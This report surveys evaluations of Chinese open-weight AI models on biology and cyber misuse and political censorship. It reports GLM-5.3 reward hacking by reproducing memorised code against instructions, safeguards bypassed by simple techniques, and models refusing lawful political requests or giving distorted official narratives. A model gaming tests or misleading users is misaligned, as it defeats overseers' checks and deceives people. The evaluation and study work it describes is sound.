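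Each of the Chinese models therefore failed to refuse at least 64% of the high-risk requests, even though the testers did not try to trick it. The other two models in this group were Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Inkling 1T, so weak refusals in biology are not limited to Chinese models. With 398 requests, the standard error is about 2.4 points, so the 25-point gap between this group and GPT-OSS is far too large to be due to chance.

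BioTIER provides little evidence that a model needs a low refusal rate to be useful to scientists. Beam answered 97.2% of the harmless requests, and the other models answered between 97.7% and 100%, including Muse Glimmer, which refused more than three quarters of the high-risk requests. But 144 harmless requests can't represent everything that working biologists need, and 149 of the high-risk requests concern legitimate research that someone could exploit, so a virologist might reasonably want answers to some of them.

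Reflection had an interest in Beam doing well. It also used three of the tested models (Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B) to decide what counted as a refusal. The choice of judges is unlikely to explain such a large gap, since a majority had to agree and refusals are usually easy to recognise. BioTIER counts a wrong or incomplete answer as a failure to refuse, so it too measures willingness to answer rather than accuracy.

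The results also show that a general safety score can be misleading. Kimi K2.6 almost matched a leading closed model in Ubicloud's tests of direct harmful requests, but on BioTIER it refused at most 35.9% of the high-risk biology requests. One likely reason is that many dangerous biology questions read like ordinary science, which makes them harder to recognise as harmful than a request for a threatening letter.

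*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested two versions of Kimi K3 on dual-use knowledge, among other topics. One ran on Moonshot's own service with its filter and reasoning both on. The other ran on another company's servers without that filter and with reasoning off. The comparison can't show how much of K3's caution comes from the filter, because any difference between the versions could come from either change.

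### Do the answers add anything to a web search?

The largest laboratory trial found no clear benefit from AI. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, who spent eight weeks in summer 2025 on tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers were off, so the trial came close to measuring how much the models help when answers aren't blocked.

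Four of the 77 people who could use AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who could not (6.6%). People in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A sceptic can reasonably conclude that a model's answers do not replace practice in the lab.

However, nine successes in total are too few to rule out a large effect. The 95% range for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the chance of success by three quarters or more than doubled it. There were also signs of a modest benefit. People with AI got further at 21 of 22 monitored steps, and 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, though the range still included no effect.

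On computer-based tasks, by contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The study included the virology and pathogen tests that Reflection later used. Novices with AI did better than experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices did not make the best use of them. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information.

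Zhang and colleagues studied fewer people than the laboratory trial did. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions over two months, and 47 people with technical training did longer programming tasks, usually one each. Participants also knew whether they had AI, which could have affected how hard they tried. Even so, the effect is large, and the lower end of its 95% range is 2.63.

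The two studies can both be right. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. It adds that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the replies. If so, trials with novices could underestimate how much AI would help a more plausible attacker.

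New work has also weakened the reassuring interpretation of the laboratory trial. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. The original analysis found that 56 people with AI requested the right materials for one task. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which made a lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle. But many had also requested wrong materials and later used those instead. Only 29 people used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and the 12 successes are 41% of that group.

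This suggests that the models' bad advice probably caused many of the failures. If the 31 people who went wrong at the planning stage had been as good at the practical work as the other 29, correct advice would have led to about 13 more successes, roughly doubling the total. That assumption is optimistic, since people who chose the wrong materials may also have been worse in the laboratory. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could well find a larger effect.

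SecureBio has also challenged the idea that inexperience protects the public. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest way to misuse biology needs only basic laboratory skills. This is the judgement of scientists with about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, not an experimental result. SecureBio exists to reduce such risks, so it has less reason than a developer to play them down.

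Reflection recently tested Kimi K3 directly and found evidence on the other side. Twenty people without a science background had five hours to write a plan for recreating a historical pandemic virus. Ten could use only Kimi K3, and the other ten only an early version of Beam. An expert graded the plans, but nobody tried them in a laboratory. Eight people in the Kimi K3 group and nine in the Beam group scored zero. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help.

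The trial can't support such a broad conclusion. It had no group with only a search engine, so it did not measure how much more either model helps than a search engine does. One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined score. Reflection treats this person as an outlier, but a rare success matters more than the average when the possible harm is so great. One high score among ten people is consistent with a true rate of such scores from about 2% to 40%. The trial does suggest that most beginners would make almost no progress in an afternoon with Kimi K3.

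None of these studies compares novices who have a Chinese model with novices who have only the internet. The two larger studies used American models from mid-2025. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, so the findings of those two studies probably apply at least as strongly to the best Chinese models now. Such models very likely help more than a web search alone with planning and data analysis. How much they help with hands-on laboratory work is still uncertain, and the main evidence that they don't help is more than a year old.

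### Removing knowledge instead of training refusals

A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous biology questions or try to keep it from learning the answers. As with hacking skills, the choice matters most once the weights are public, because people can then train the model to stop refusing and get any dangerous knowledge it has.

Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss further, reducing its refusals of unsafe requests to almost zero while largely preserving its general ability. They did not retrain the DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models they compared it with, and warn that their results therefore understate what someone could get from those models.

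One way to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model is to remove documents about biological threats from its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this with questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did no better than chance on some types of question, and their general knowledge hardly suffered. Filtering worked about as well as a leading method of suppressing knowledge after training, and it also held up against attacks through prompts. The study presents filtering as a safeguard that resists tampering, which open-weight models need because anyone can modify them.

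Filtering only some of the dangerous material out of a model's training data may have very little effect. OpenAI cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half, but the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and was trained without such a cut. Moonshot's removal of hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro had a similarly modest effect. A model can presumably learn the same facts from many different documents, so a filter has to catch nearly all of them.

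Filtering has other limits. A model that can browse the web may look up what its developer left out, and OpenAI has found that browsing substantially improves scores on biology risk tests. Filtering also removes knowledge for every user, not only criminals. A model without detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses would be less useful to a hospital laboratory, whereas a trained refusal can at least take account of the user's stated purpose.

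The high scores of Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max on the pathogen test suggest that their developers filtered this subject from the training data only partly or not at all. For these models, protection against biological misuse depends mainly on refusals, which already fail on most high-risk requests. The developers could filter the training data for future models, but copies already downloaded would keep the knowledge.

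## Do the models refuse to help with cyberattacks?

Chinese open-weight models mostly comply with hacking requests presented as technical tasks. GLM-5.2 refuses most requests that state a criminal purpose. But when testers had the models work through attacks step by step, neither GLM-5.2 nor GLM-5.3 refused, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. These weak safeguards mattered less in early 2026, when the models were still poor at completing attacks, than they have since Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August.

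### Thirty requests and ten tasks

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 found that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, with or without a public jailbreak, but none of ten tasks that required turning a known browser flaw into a working attack (an exploit).

Each of the 30 requests is a single message that states its harmful purpose. The ten tasks come from ExploitBench. In each, the model receives a flawed version of V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and the patch that repairs the flaw. It then writes code, runs it, reads the result and tries again. The benchmark checks for 16 abilities, from crashing the engine to arbitrary code execution. The last is the most serious because an attacker who can run any code they choose can take over the target.

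CAISI's 30 requests make a harmful purpose apparent, which would probably be a reason to refuse them. The ExploitBench tasks involve finding ways to exploit software, and that work is the same whether the person requesting it wants to secure the software or attack it.

Single-question tests show whether a model recognises a harmful purpose when the user states it. But an agent building an exploit mostly reads code, error messages and its own notes, which may never mention a victim, so each step can look like ordinary debugging. To refuse, the model would have to infer the purpose from this technical material and then abandon the job, possibly after many steps.

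CAISI's explanation is that GLM-5.2's safeguards do not fully work without "overtly malicious framing". That is plausible, but the number of steps could also matter. The 30 requests are openly malicious and need one reply, while the exploit tasks have no stated bad purpose and need many steps. Repeating the exploit tasks with a stated criminal purpose would show which difference matters more.

Ten tasks are also a small sample. A model that refuses such tasks a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance (0.75^10) of refusing none of the ten. All ten involve the same piece of software, so they are weak evidence of how GLM-5.2 would handle other long tasks, such as a fraud campaign.

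Whether a model should refuse this work is debatable, since security engineers build exploits to prove that a flaw is serious. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The developer of an open-weight model can't check who runs a downloaded copy, so any refusal has to be based only on the text of the prompt, and a criminal can leave the purpose out of it.

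### SaferAI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused nothing

SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web. This seems to contradict CAISI's tests, in which the same model refused most cyber requests.

The two results probably come from different kinds of test. SaferAI's cyber tasks formed a benchmark of what models can do, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the benchmark on it. A tester measuring skill has no reason to write a criminal purpose into the task. If SaferAI's tasks stated no such purpose, its finding that GLM-5.2 refused nothing agrees with CAISI's result on the ten exploit tasks but does not apply to the 30 malicious requests. The finding would then be true only of technical tasks, not of the model in general.

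Wording may also explain the biology result. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models did, so it must have declined some. A dual-use task can look more like ordinary science than a question CAISI chose because it was sensitive.

A company checking its own software with Opus 4.7 could also meet the refusals that stopped SaferAI. SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in skill on cyber and biology tasks, but because of the refusals, it has no complete score for Opus 4.7 on this benchmark to support the cyber comparison.

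Henry Papadatos of SaferAI said that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". He meant that safeguards matter as much as capability. A slightly weaker model that never refuses may be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that usually refuses, if the weaker model can still do the task.

### Kimi K3 in a simulated company network

In the joint test by UK AISI and CAISI in July 2026, Kimi K3 was more capable than GLM-5.2 but no better protected against misuse. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack a simulated network. The institutes do not report a refusal rate, so K3 may have refused some requests, but not often enough to hinder the testing.

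On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable American models averaged 20 (49%). A model with a true success rate of 7% would fail all 41 about 5% of the time, so K3's true rate could be a little above zero, but it could not plausibly be near the American models' rate.

The second test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. An attack has 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model starts with access to the network and can process up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading American models step 28.5.

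K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. The two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven of ten. K3's result is consistent with a true success rate from about 2% to 40%. An attacker who keeps trying can succeed even at a low rate. If each run had a 10% chance of success, ten independent runs would have a 65% chance of producing at least one complete attack.

That calculation applies only to the simulation. The simulated network has no defenders or defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The designers also built in a path for the attack to follow. On a real network, nine failed attempts might well alert somebody before the tenth. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

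CAISI ran the American models without their filters, as in its other capability tests, so the scores overstate the advantage a criminal would get from choosing an American model over K3.

These results were preliminary. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, also published in July, included a plan to test K3 on a broader set of tasks once its weights were public.

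### How many months behind are the open models?

To measure how far an open model lags behind closed ones, UK AISI finds the closed model whose scores the open model matches and counts the months between their releases. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

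The main evidence comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. UK AISI rates 18 of them as suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

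Both models did worse on long attacks than on short tasks. In The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models for hacking even when new. UK AISI gives this result less weight than the short-task results because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. UK AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a particular hacking skill or loses track of a long plan.

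UK AISI reports refusals from only one of the two models, DeepSeek V4 Pro. It occasionally declined a short task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), but complied after being asked again a few times.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro included one cyber benchmark, a set of 285 difficult exercises in breaking into deliberately vulnerable programs. V4 Pro scored 32%, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. Opus 4.6 scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%.

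The 32% is partly an estimate, because V4 Pro attempted only some of the exercises. CAISI filled in the rest with a method from school testing that gives every model an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ. The chance that a model solves a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves the task half the time, and one whose ability is a point higher solves it 73% of the time. CAISI can therefore estimate V4 Pro's ability from the exercises the model attempted and predict its results on the others. The joint test of Kimi K3 used a similar method, but its estimate of K3's cyber ability has an unusually wide margin of error because it depends on ExploitBench alone.

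A single score for hacking ability works well if a model is about equally good at all kinds of hacking. If its skills are uneven, its score depends on which tasks the tester chose. Estimates of how many months a model lags behind have the same problem, which became important with GLM-5.3.

Price matters as well as skill. At the developers' advertised prices, UK AISI estimates that one full run of the simulated network attack costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Those extra runs would help little if they all stalled at the same early step, so low prices help most with tasks that a model can already do some of the time. Costs on rented or private hardware may differ from these prices.

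UK AISI described the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare with the best closed ones before similar skills become available without safeguards. It warned that its estimate could not be used to predict how soon open models would match the large advances seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

### What outside testers found in GLM-5.3

According to Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, CAISI assessed GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities on 17 September 2026, about three weeks after Z.ai published the weights, and found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model in cyber. Four organisations have published ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 or both, counting UK AISI's joint work with CAISI. The scores below are the share of available points each model earned.

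| Source of the score | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 24.4% | 54.4% | Not given |
| CAISI | 21.4% | About 61%, best of three attempts | 38.1% |
| UK AISI and CAISI | 24% | Not tested | Not given |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, first set-up | 17.5% | 3.8% | 32.6% |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, revised set-up | 21.0% | 52.1% | Not repeated |

Apart from one very low score, the testers' results agree that GLM-5.3 scores more than twice as high as its predecessor. CAISI's score of 61% is probably higher than the others because CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task, while Japan's institute allowed one. The 61% does not show that GLM-5.3 overtook Mythos Preview, which scored 57.2% in CAISI's July assessment, because that assessment does not mention taking the best of several attempts.

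GLM-5.3's 3.8% score came from a problem with the test, as 日本時事新聞 explains. In the first run by Japan's institute, the model averaged 0.61 points out of 16 and seemed much weaker than GLM-5.2. The institute read the logs and found that on 32 of the 41 tasks, GLM-5.3 had never called the tool that scores an exploit. It may have written working code on those tasks, but it got no points for code it didn't submit.

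The institute then changed three settings that control how the test passes the model's earlier reasoning back to it. After that, GLM-5.3 submitted code on every task and averaged 8.34 points. Because the institute changed all three settings together, it can't say which mattered most. An attacker can change the same settings, so the institute warns that failing to find a capability under one set of conditions does not prove that a model lacks it.

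GLM-5.3 reached the benchmark's highest level on eight of the 41 tasks, compared with one for Claude Opus 4.8 and none for GLM-5.2. On seven of those eight, it achieved arbitrary code execution, which Kimi K3 had not done at all in July. The whole test cost about $679 at list prices, or roughly $85 for each task on which GLM-5.3 reached the highest level.

GLM-5.3's lead over Opus 4.8 is less certain than its lead over GLM-5.2, because Japan's institute repeated the test only for the two GLM models. It published its Opus score on 2 October, before it changed the settings. CAISI gave Opus a higher score, 38.1%, but that is still well below GLM-5.3's 52.1%, so GLM-5.3 is probably better at this kind of work.

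The 2 October report concluded that the spread of advanced exploit skills to open-weight models had been limited so far. It compared GLM-5.2 with two Claude models, although GLM-5.3 had been out for five weeks. Within a month, the institute's own retest contradicted that conclusion.

These results don't show that GLM-5.3 can break into an up-to-date browser. The test runs V8 without the sandbox and other protections that surround it in a real browser. The flaws were also already known, and the model's training data may include published analyses or even exploits for some of them.

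Irregular tested a different skill, planning and carrying out a long attack. Its 13 scenarios draw on real incidents and take place in simulated networks, where each stage depends on the one before. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once. Irregular had not seen a better result from an open-weight model. Irregular's earlier report, *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, found that GLM-5.2 often managed the first stages of an attack but completed no scenario.

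The lack of refusals in these 13 scenarios adds to CAISI's result on GLM-5.2's ten exploit tasks. Attacking a network in stages is harder to mistake for routine debugging than studying a flaw in one program, so the lack of refusals suggests that a model may continue an agentic task even when the aim is fairly obvious. However, GLM-5.3 could also have recognised the scenarios as exercises.

Fasano and colleagues report that in Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells closed models, so it gains if customers or governments decide that open weights are too dangerous. As in CAISI's safeguard tests, only the American models had filters, so the gap does not show how well each company trained its model to refuse. Irregular, which has no competing model to sell, saw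 no refusals from GLM-5.3, so the evidence for Anthropic's main point does not come from Anthropic alone.

Estimates of how far GLM-5.3 lags behind the best closed models vary with the skill tested. On an index that combines cyber benchmarks, it scored where those models had been six to seven months earlier, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis from the research group Epoch AI. The gap looks shorter for building exploits. In 410 attempts each, GLM-5.3 produced 50 exploits (12.2%) and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced less than five months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, produced 56 (13.7%), according to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?*, a summary of Anthropic's study for a Spanish-language technology blog. The difference of 1.5 percentage points is smaller than its standard error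 of about 2.3, so the test does not show that either model is better.

AsiaOne reports that GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models in Irregular's scenarios, which involve long attacks. Pogorelec writes that Irregular first saw this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. GLM-5.3 is thus close to the best closed models of spring 2026 at turning a known flaw into an attack, but further behind at using such an attack to move through a network. Defenders who plan for a delay of "six months" may have less time than that to prepare for models that can turn known flaws into attacks.

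### Did GLM-5.3 find the flaws or remember the code?

Irregular also planted flaws in open-source software and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Pogorelec reports that in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model wrote out the original code from memory, which helped it find the flaw. A model that remembers the correct version of a program can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions. In some runs the recalled code gave the first clue, and in others it supported something the model had already noticed.

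The high scores therefore probably overstate how well GLM-5.3 would find flaws in software it has never seen, such as a bank's private code. They may also overstate its ability to find unknown flaws in well-known programs, because no corrected version exists for it to have memorized. Cutting off internet access during a test doesn't solve the problem, since the memorized code is in the model's weights. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models, so this is a reason to distrust the benchmark as much as GLM-5.3.

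In separate tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to write out code from memory. The model repeatedly reproduced code word for word anyway and used it to reach correct answers, so a grader who checked only the answers would have missed the violation. Irregular classes this as reward hacking, which means getting the expected result by breaking a rule essential to the task.

This matters to defenders as well as testers. A company might give GLM-5.3 access to its systems to look for weaknesses but tell it to leave certain machines alone. Irregular advises companies to check how reliably the model obeys such limits before giving it more freedom, and to monitor its reasoning as well as its results.

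### What defenders gain from open models

Defenders need many of the same skills as attackers, and open-weight models give them some advantages that a closed service can't. UK AISI says organisations can run them without sending data to the developer and adapt them to particular jobs. A hospital that isn't allowed to send its code or records to an outside company could still have GLM-5.3 check its systems. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists code review, sorting newly reported flaws by urgency and investigating incidents as suitable uses. It adds that an organisation running its own copy must provide its own access controls, logs and monitoring.

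Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 found more than 2,400 flaws in 269 public software projects, including operating systems and browser engines, and that some of the flaws were about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). If the projects' maintainers confirm that the flaws were previously unknown, GLM-5.3 can do more than recall code it has seen before.

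But closed models can help defenders in the same way. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. The case for open weights is therefore strongest for those such programmes leave out, including small companies, volunteer programmers and organisations in countries where American developers do not offer access.

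A flaw also stays dangerous until someone writes a fix and users install it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn published browser fixes into working exploits before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. So open models that help defenders find flaws faster may do little good unless the fixes also reach users faster.

Japan's institute suggests that security teams use the test results to decide which flaws to fix first. Teams have more flaws than they have time to fix, and current rankings don't account for what a particular AI model can exploit. If GLM-5.3 exploited a flaw in a test and a team runs the affected software, the team could move that repair up its list. The institute has not tested whether this leads to better decisions, according to 日本時事新聞.

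In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that private copies of open models matter more to crime than stronger models that companies keep under control. He thinks criminal groups could gain more from a moderately good agent that helps with every stage of an attack and runs where no provider can see it, because they are not usually short of one rare skill. Irregular found that GLM-5.2 could not complete a single scenario, which weakens this argument for that model, although an attacker could take over the stages where it failed. GLM-5.3 fits Saxe's description better.

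A commentary in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It recommends that governments put less effort into export bans and compulsory guardrails and more into securing government and company systems. Better security would help whatever happens to open models. But guardrails can still help, because a delay of even a few months is useful if defenders use it to fix the flaws that the next open model will be able to exploit.

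By 6 October 2026, more than five weeks after Z.ai published the weights, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter *Interconnects*, thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of a known attack counts against the most alarming predictions, but five weeks is a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool and investigators to discover and explain an attack. Private copies also leave no records with the developer, and 日本時事新聞 mentions reports of attackers running open-weight models on cloud servers they had taken over. Investigators could easily see the damage from such an attack without learning which model the attackers had used.

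## What do the models refuse or distort on political questions?

Chinese open-weight models refuse many lawful requests about Chinese politics. When they answer, they sometimes repeat the government's position, especially in Chinese. Part of this behaviour is in the weights, so people who download the models get it too. The developers' own services also apply filters.

The models refuse political requests about China much more often than requests about weapons. In Reflection's test, Qwen 3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6 each refused at most 35.9% of the high-risk biology requests. In a study of peaceful political activity, the same two models, along with DeepSeek and ByteDance's Doubao, refused 86% of the requests about China.

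### The same request in different countries

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 72 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent politics, such as organising a petition. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. In English, the four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests about China, 24.0% of those about foreign democracies and 28.5% of those about invented places. General caution can't explain the gap, because the versions differed only in the names of the cities and the government. Kimi K2.6, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it only pointed the user towards official channels.

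The models refused requests to organise people more often than requests to criticise a government. Across all three settings, they refused 59.7% of requests to mobilise others and 32.6% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They refused 53.7% of requests to mobilise people even when the aim was to support the government. Earlier research found that censors on Chinese social media similarly removed calls for collective action more consistently than criticism. But the models also refused 41.7% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone, so they seem to refuse a wider range of requests than that research would predict.

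Liu and colleagues counted responses blocked by a company's filter as refusals, so these rates reflect the filters as well as the weights. The models that refused most often were not necessarily the hardest to get around.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu compared models from different countries on 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the subjects from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events censored on Chinese social media, and asked most models each question 100 times. In Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time, while the American models' refusal rates ranged from zero to 2.8%. The difference was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that DeepSeek refuses because of the subject rather than a general weakness in the model.

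The questions date from June 2023, and three of the four Chinese models are also from that year, so only the DeepSeek result is very informative about recent models. Models also refused some questions that had little to do with politics. DeepSeek declined to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

### CAISI's count of official narratives

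CAISI's September 2025 study of DeepSeek examined the content of the models' answers. According to NIST, the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

The underlying rates are fairly low. Ticong reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2–3% for the American models. V3.1 was therefore about twice as likely as the American models to repeat a narrative in English and four to six times as likely in Chinese. The fourfold figure presumably averages over both languages and all three DeepSeek models.

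CAISI's method starts with a set of politically sensitive questions and a list of party talking points that an answer might repeat. For each question, CAISI works out the share of the talking points with which the model's answer agrees. It then averages these shares. If the answer to question i agrees with a of the m talking points listed for it, the score over N questions is

score = (1/N) × Σ (aᵢ / mᵢ)

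A model scores 25% if it repeats one of four talking points in every answer, or if it repeats all four in a quarter of its answers and none in the rest. These two patterns would mislead users in very different ways.

CAISI built its private benchmarks with academic institutions and other federal agencies, none of them named in NIST's announcement. These benchmarks probably include the political questions. If so, the American government helped decide which statements count as misleading Chinese narratives. CAISI described the results as preliminary, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*.

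CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions in four languages. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Its score in Chinese was close to that of DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. Kimi's 26% isn't directly comparable with V3.1's 12%, because the questions differed.

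CAISI's score measures agreement with the talking points, not refusal to answer, although CAISI calls models with high scores "censored". A model that declined every question would presumably score close to zero. Kimi's low scores in Spanish and Arabic therefore do not prove that it answers freely in those languages. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of questions about political figures, found that DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often in Arabic. Its count of refusals included answers in which a model said it did not know the politician, so some of those refusals were harmless.

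### Refusing, evading or giving the official line

In *R1dacted* (2025), Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues collected about 10,030 English prompts that DeepSeek R1 censored and that three other models did not treat as harmful. R1 refused only 2.7% of them outright. For the other 97.3%, it skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China, which a test that counted only refusals would have missed. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for instance, it replied that Taiwan had always been part of China and that reunification would surely come.

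Naseh and colleagues kept only prompts that R1 had censored, so the 97.3% does not measure how often R1 censors political questions. They removed harmful prompts because an older set of 1,156 questions had mixed political questions with dangerous ones. OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of that older set. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the security firm Promptfoo had tested DeepSeek with 1,156 questions, probably the same ones. If so, many of the refusals in that test may have had little to do with Chinese censorship.

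The language of the question affects how a model avoids answering. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the Chinese models evaded 23% of the political requests, for example by sending the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. The gap in outright refusals between requests about China and those about foreign countries shrank from 62 percentage points in English to about 20 in Chinese. Counting evasions as refusals widened the gap in Chinese, but it remained smaller than in English.

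Wrong answers can be harder to notice than refusals, which at least tell the user to look elsewhere. Pan and Xu rated about 22% of DeepSeek's Chinese answers as completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the American models they checked. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner who died in detention in 2017, as a Japanese scientist, and someone who has never heard of him might believe it. Reporters Without Borders tested three Chinese chatbots for *Controlling information in the age of AI*, and none gave any information about Liu. A model can also make such errors because it lacks the information, so not every wrong answer is censorship.

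Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and the filing standard limits how often a model may refuse ordinary questions about Chinese politics. These rules encourage developers to train their models to answer with the government's position, which can satisfy both requirements. A user in Brazil who downloads the weights gets the same answers, although no Chinese rule requires them there.

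### What is in the weights and what a filter adds

DeepSeek R1 is the best case for separating the model's own refusals and distortions from filtering added by the service, because researchers have studied it in the app, through DeepSeek's API and as downloaded weights.

In the official app, filters check both the user's messages and the model's replies. These filters can interrupt or overwrite an answer about the 1989 Tiananmen protests, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). A user may see an answer begin and then disappear, which can't happen with a private copy of the model that has no filter.

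The API blocked much less. For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 subjects that the authorities had censored. For 12 of them (1.9%), the service returned an error or an empty reply. For another 72 (11.1%), the model's reasoning used key terms from the question but its final answer contained none of those terms. Neither happened with any of the 20 comparison subjects. Matching words is a crude test, since an answer can discuss a subject in other terms, but missing terms still suggest that something changed between the reasoning and the answer.

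Naseh and colleagues found that R1's refusals and stock answers on political questions persist when people run the weights themselves. Much of the censorship is therefore trained into the model, though the app adds more visible censorship of its own.

The API filter matters more for Kimi. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will help with influence campaigns, included 200 prompts with claims critical of China. Moonshot's API blocked 55 of them (27.5%) before Kimi K3 could answer. Overall, K3's compliance was 64 percentage points lower on these prompts than on harmless political claims. The filter would account for at most 27.5 of those points, even if K3 would have complied with every blocked prompt, so more than half of the drop seems to come from the model.

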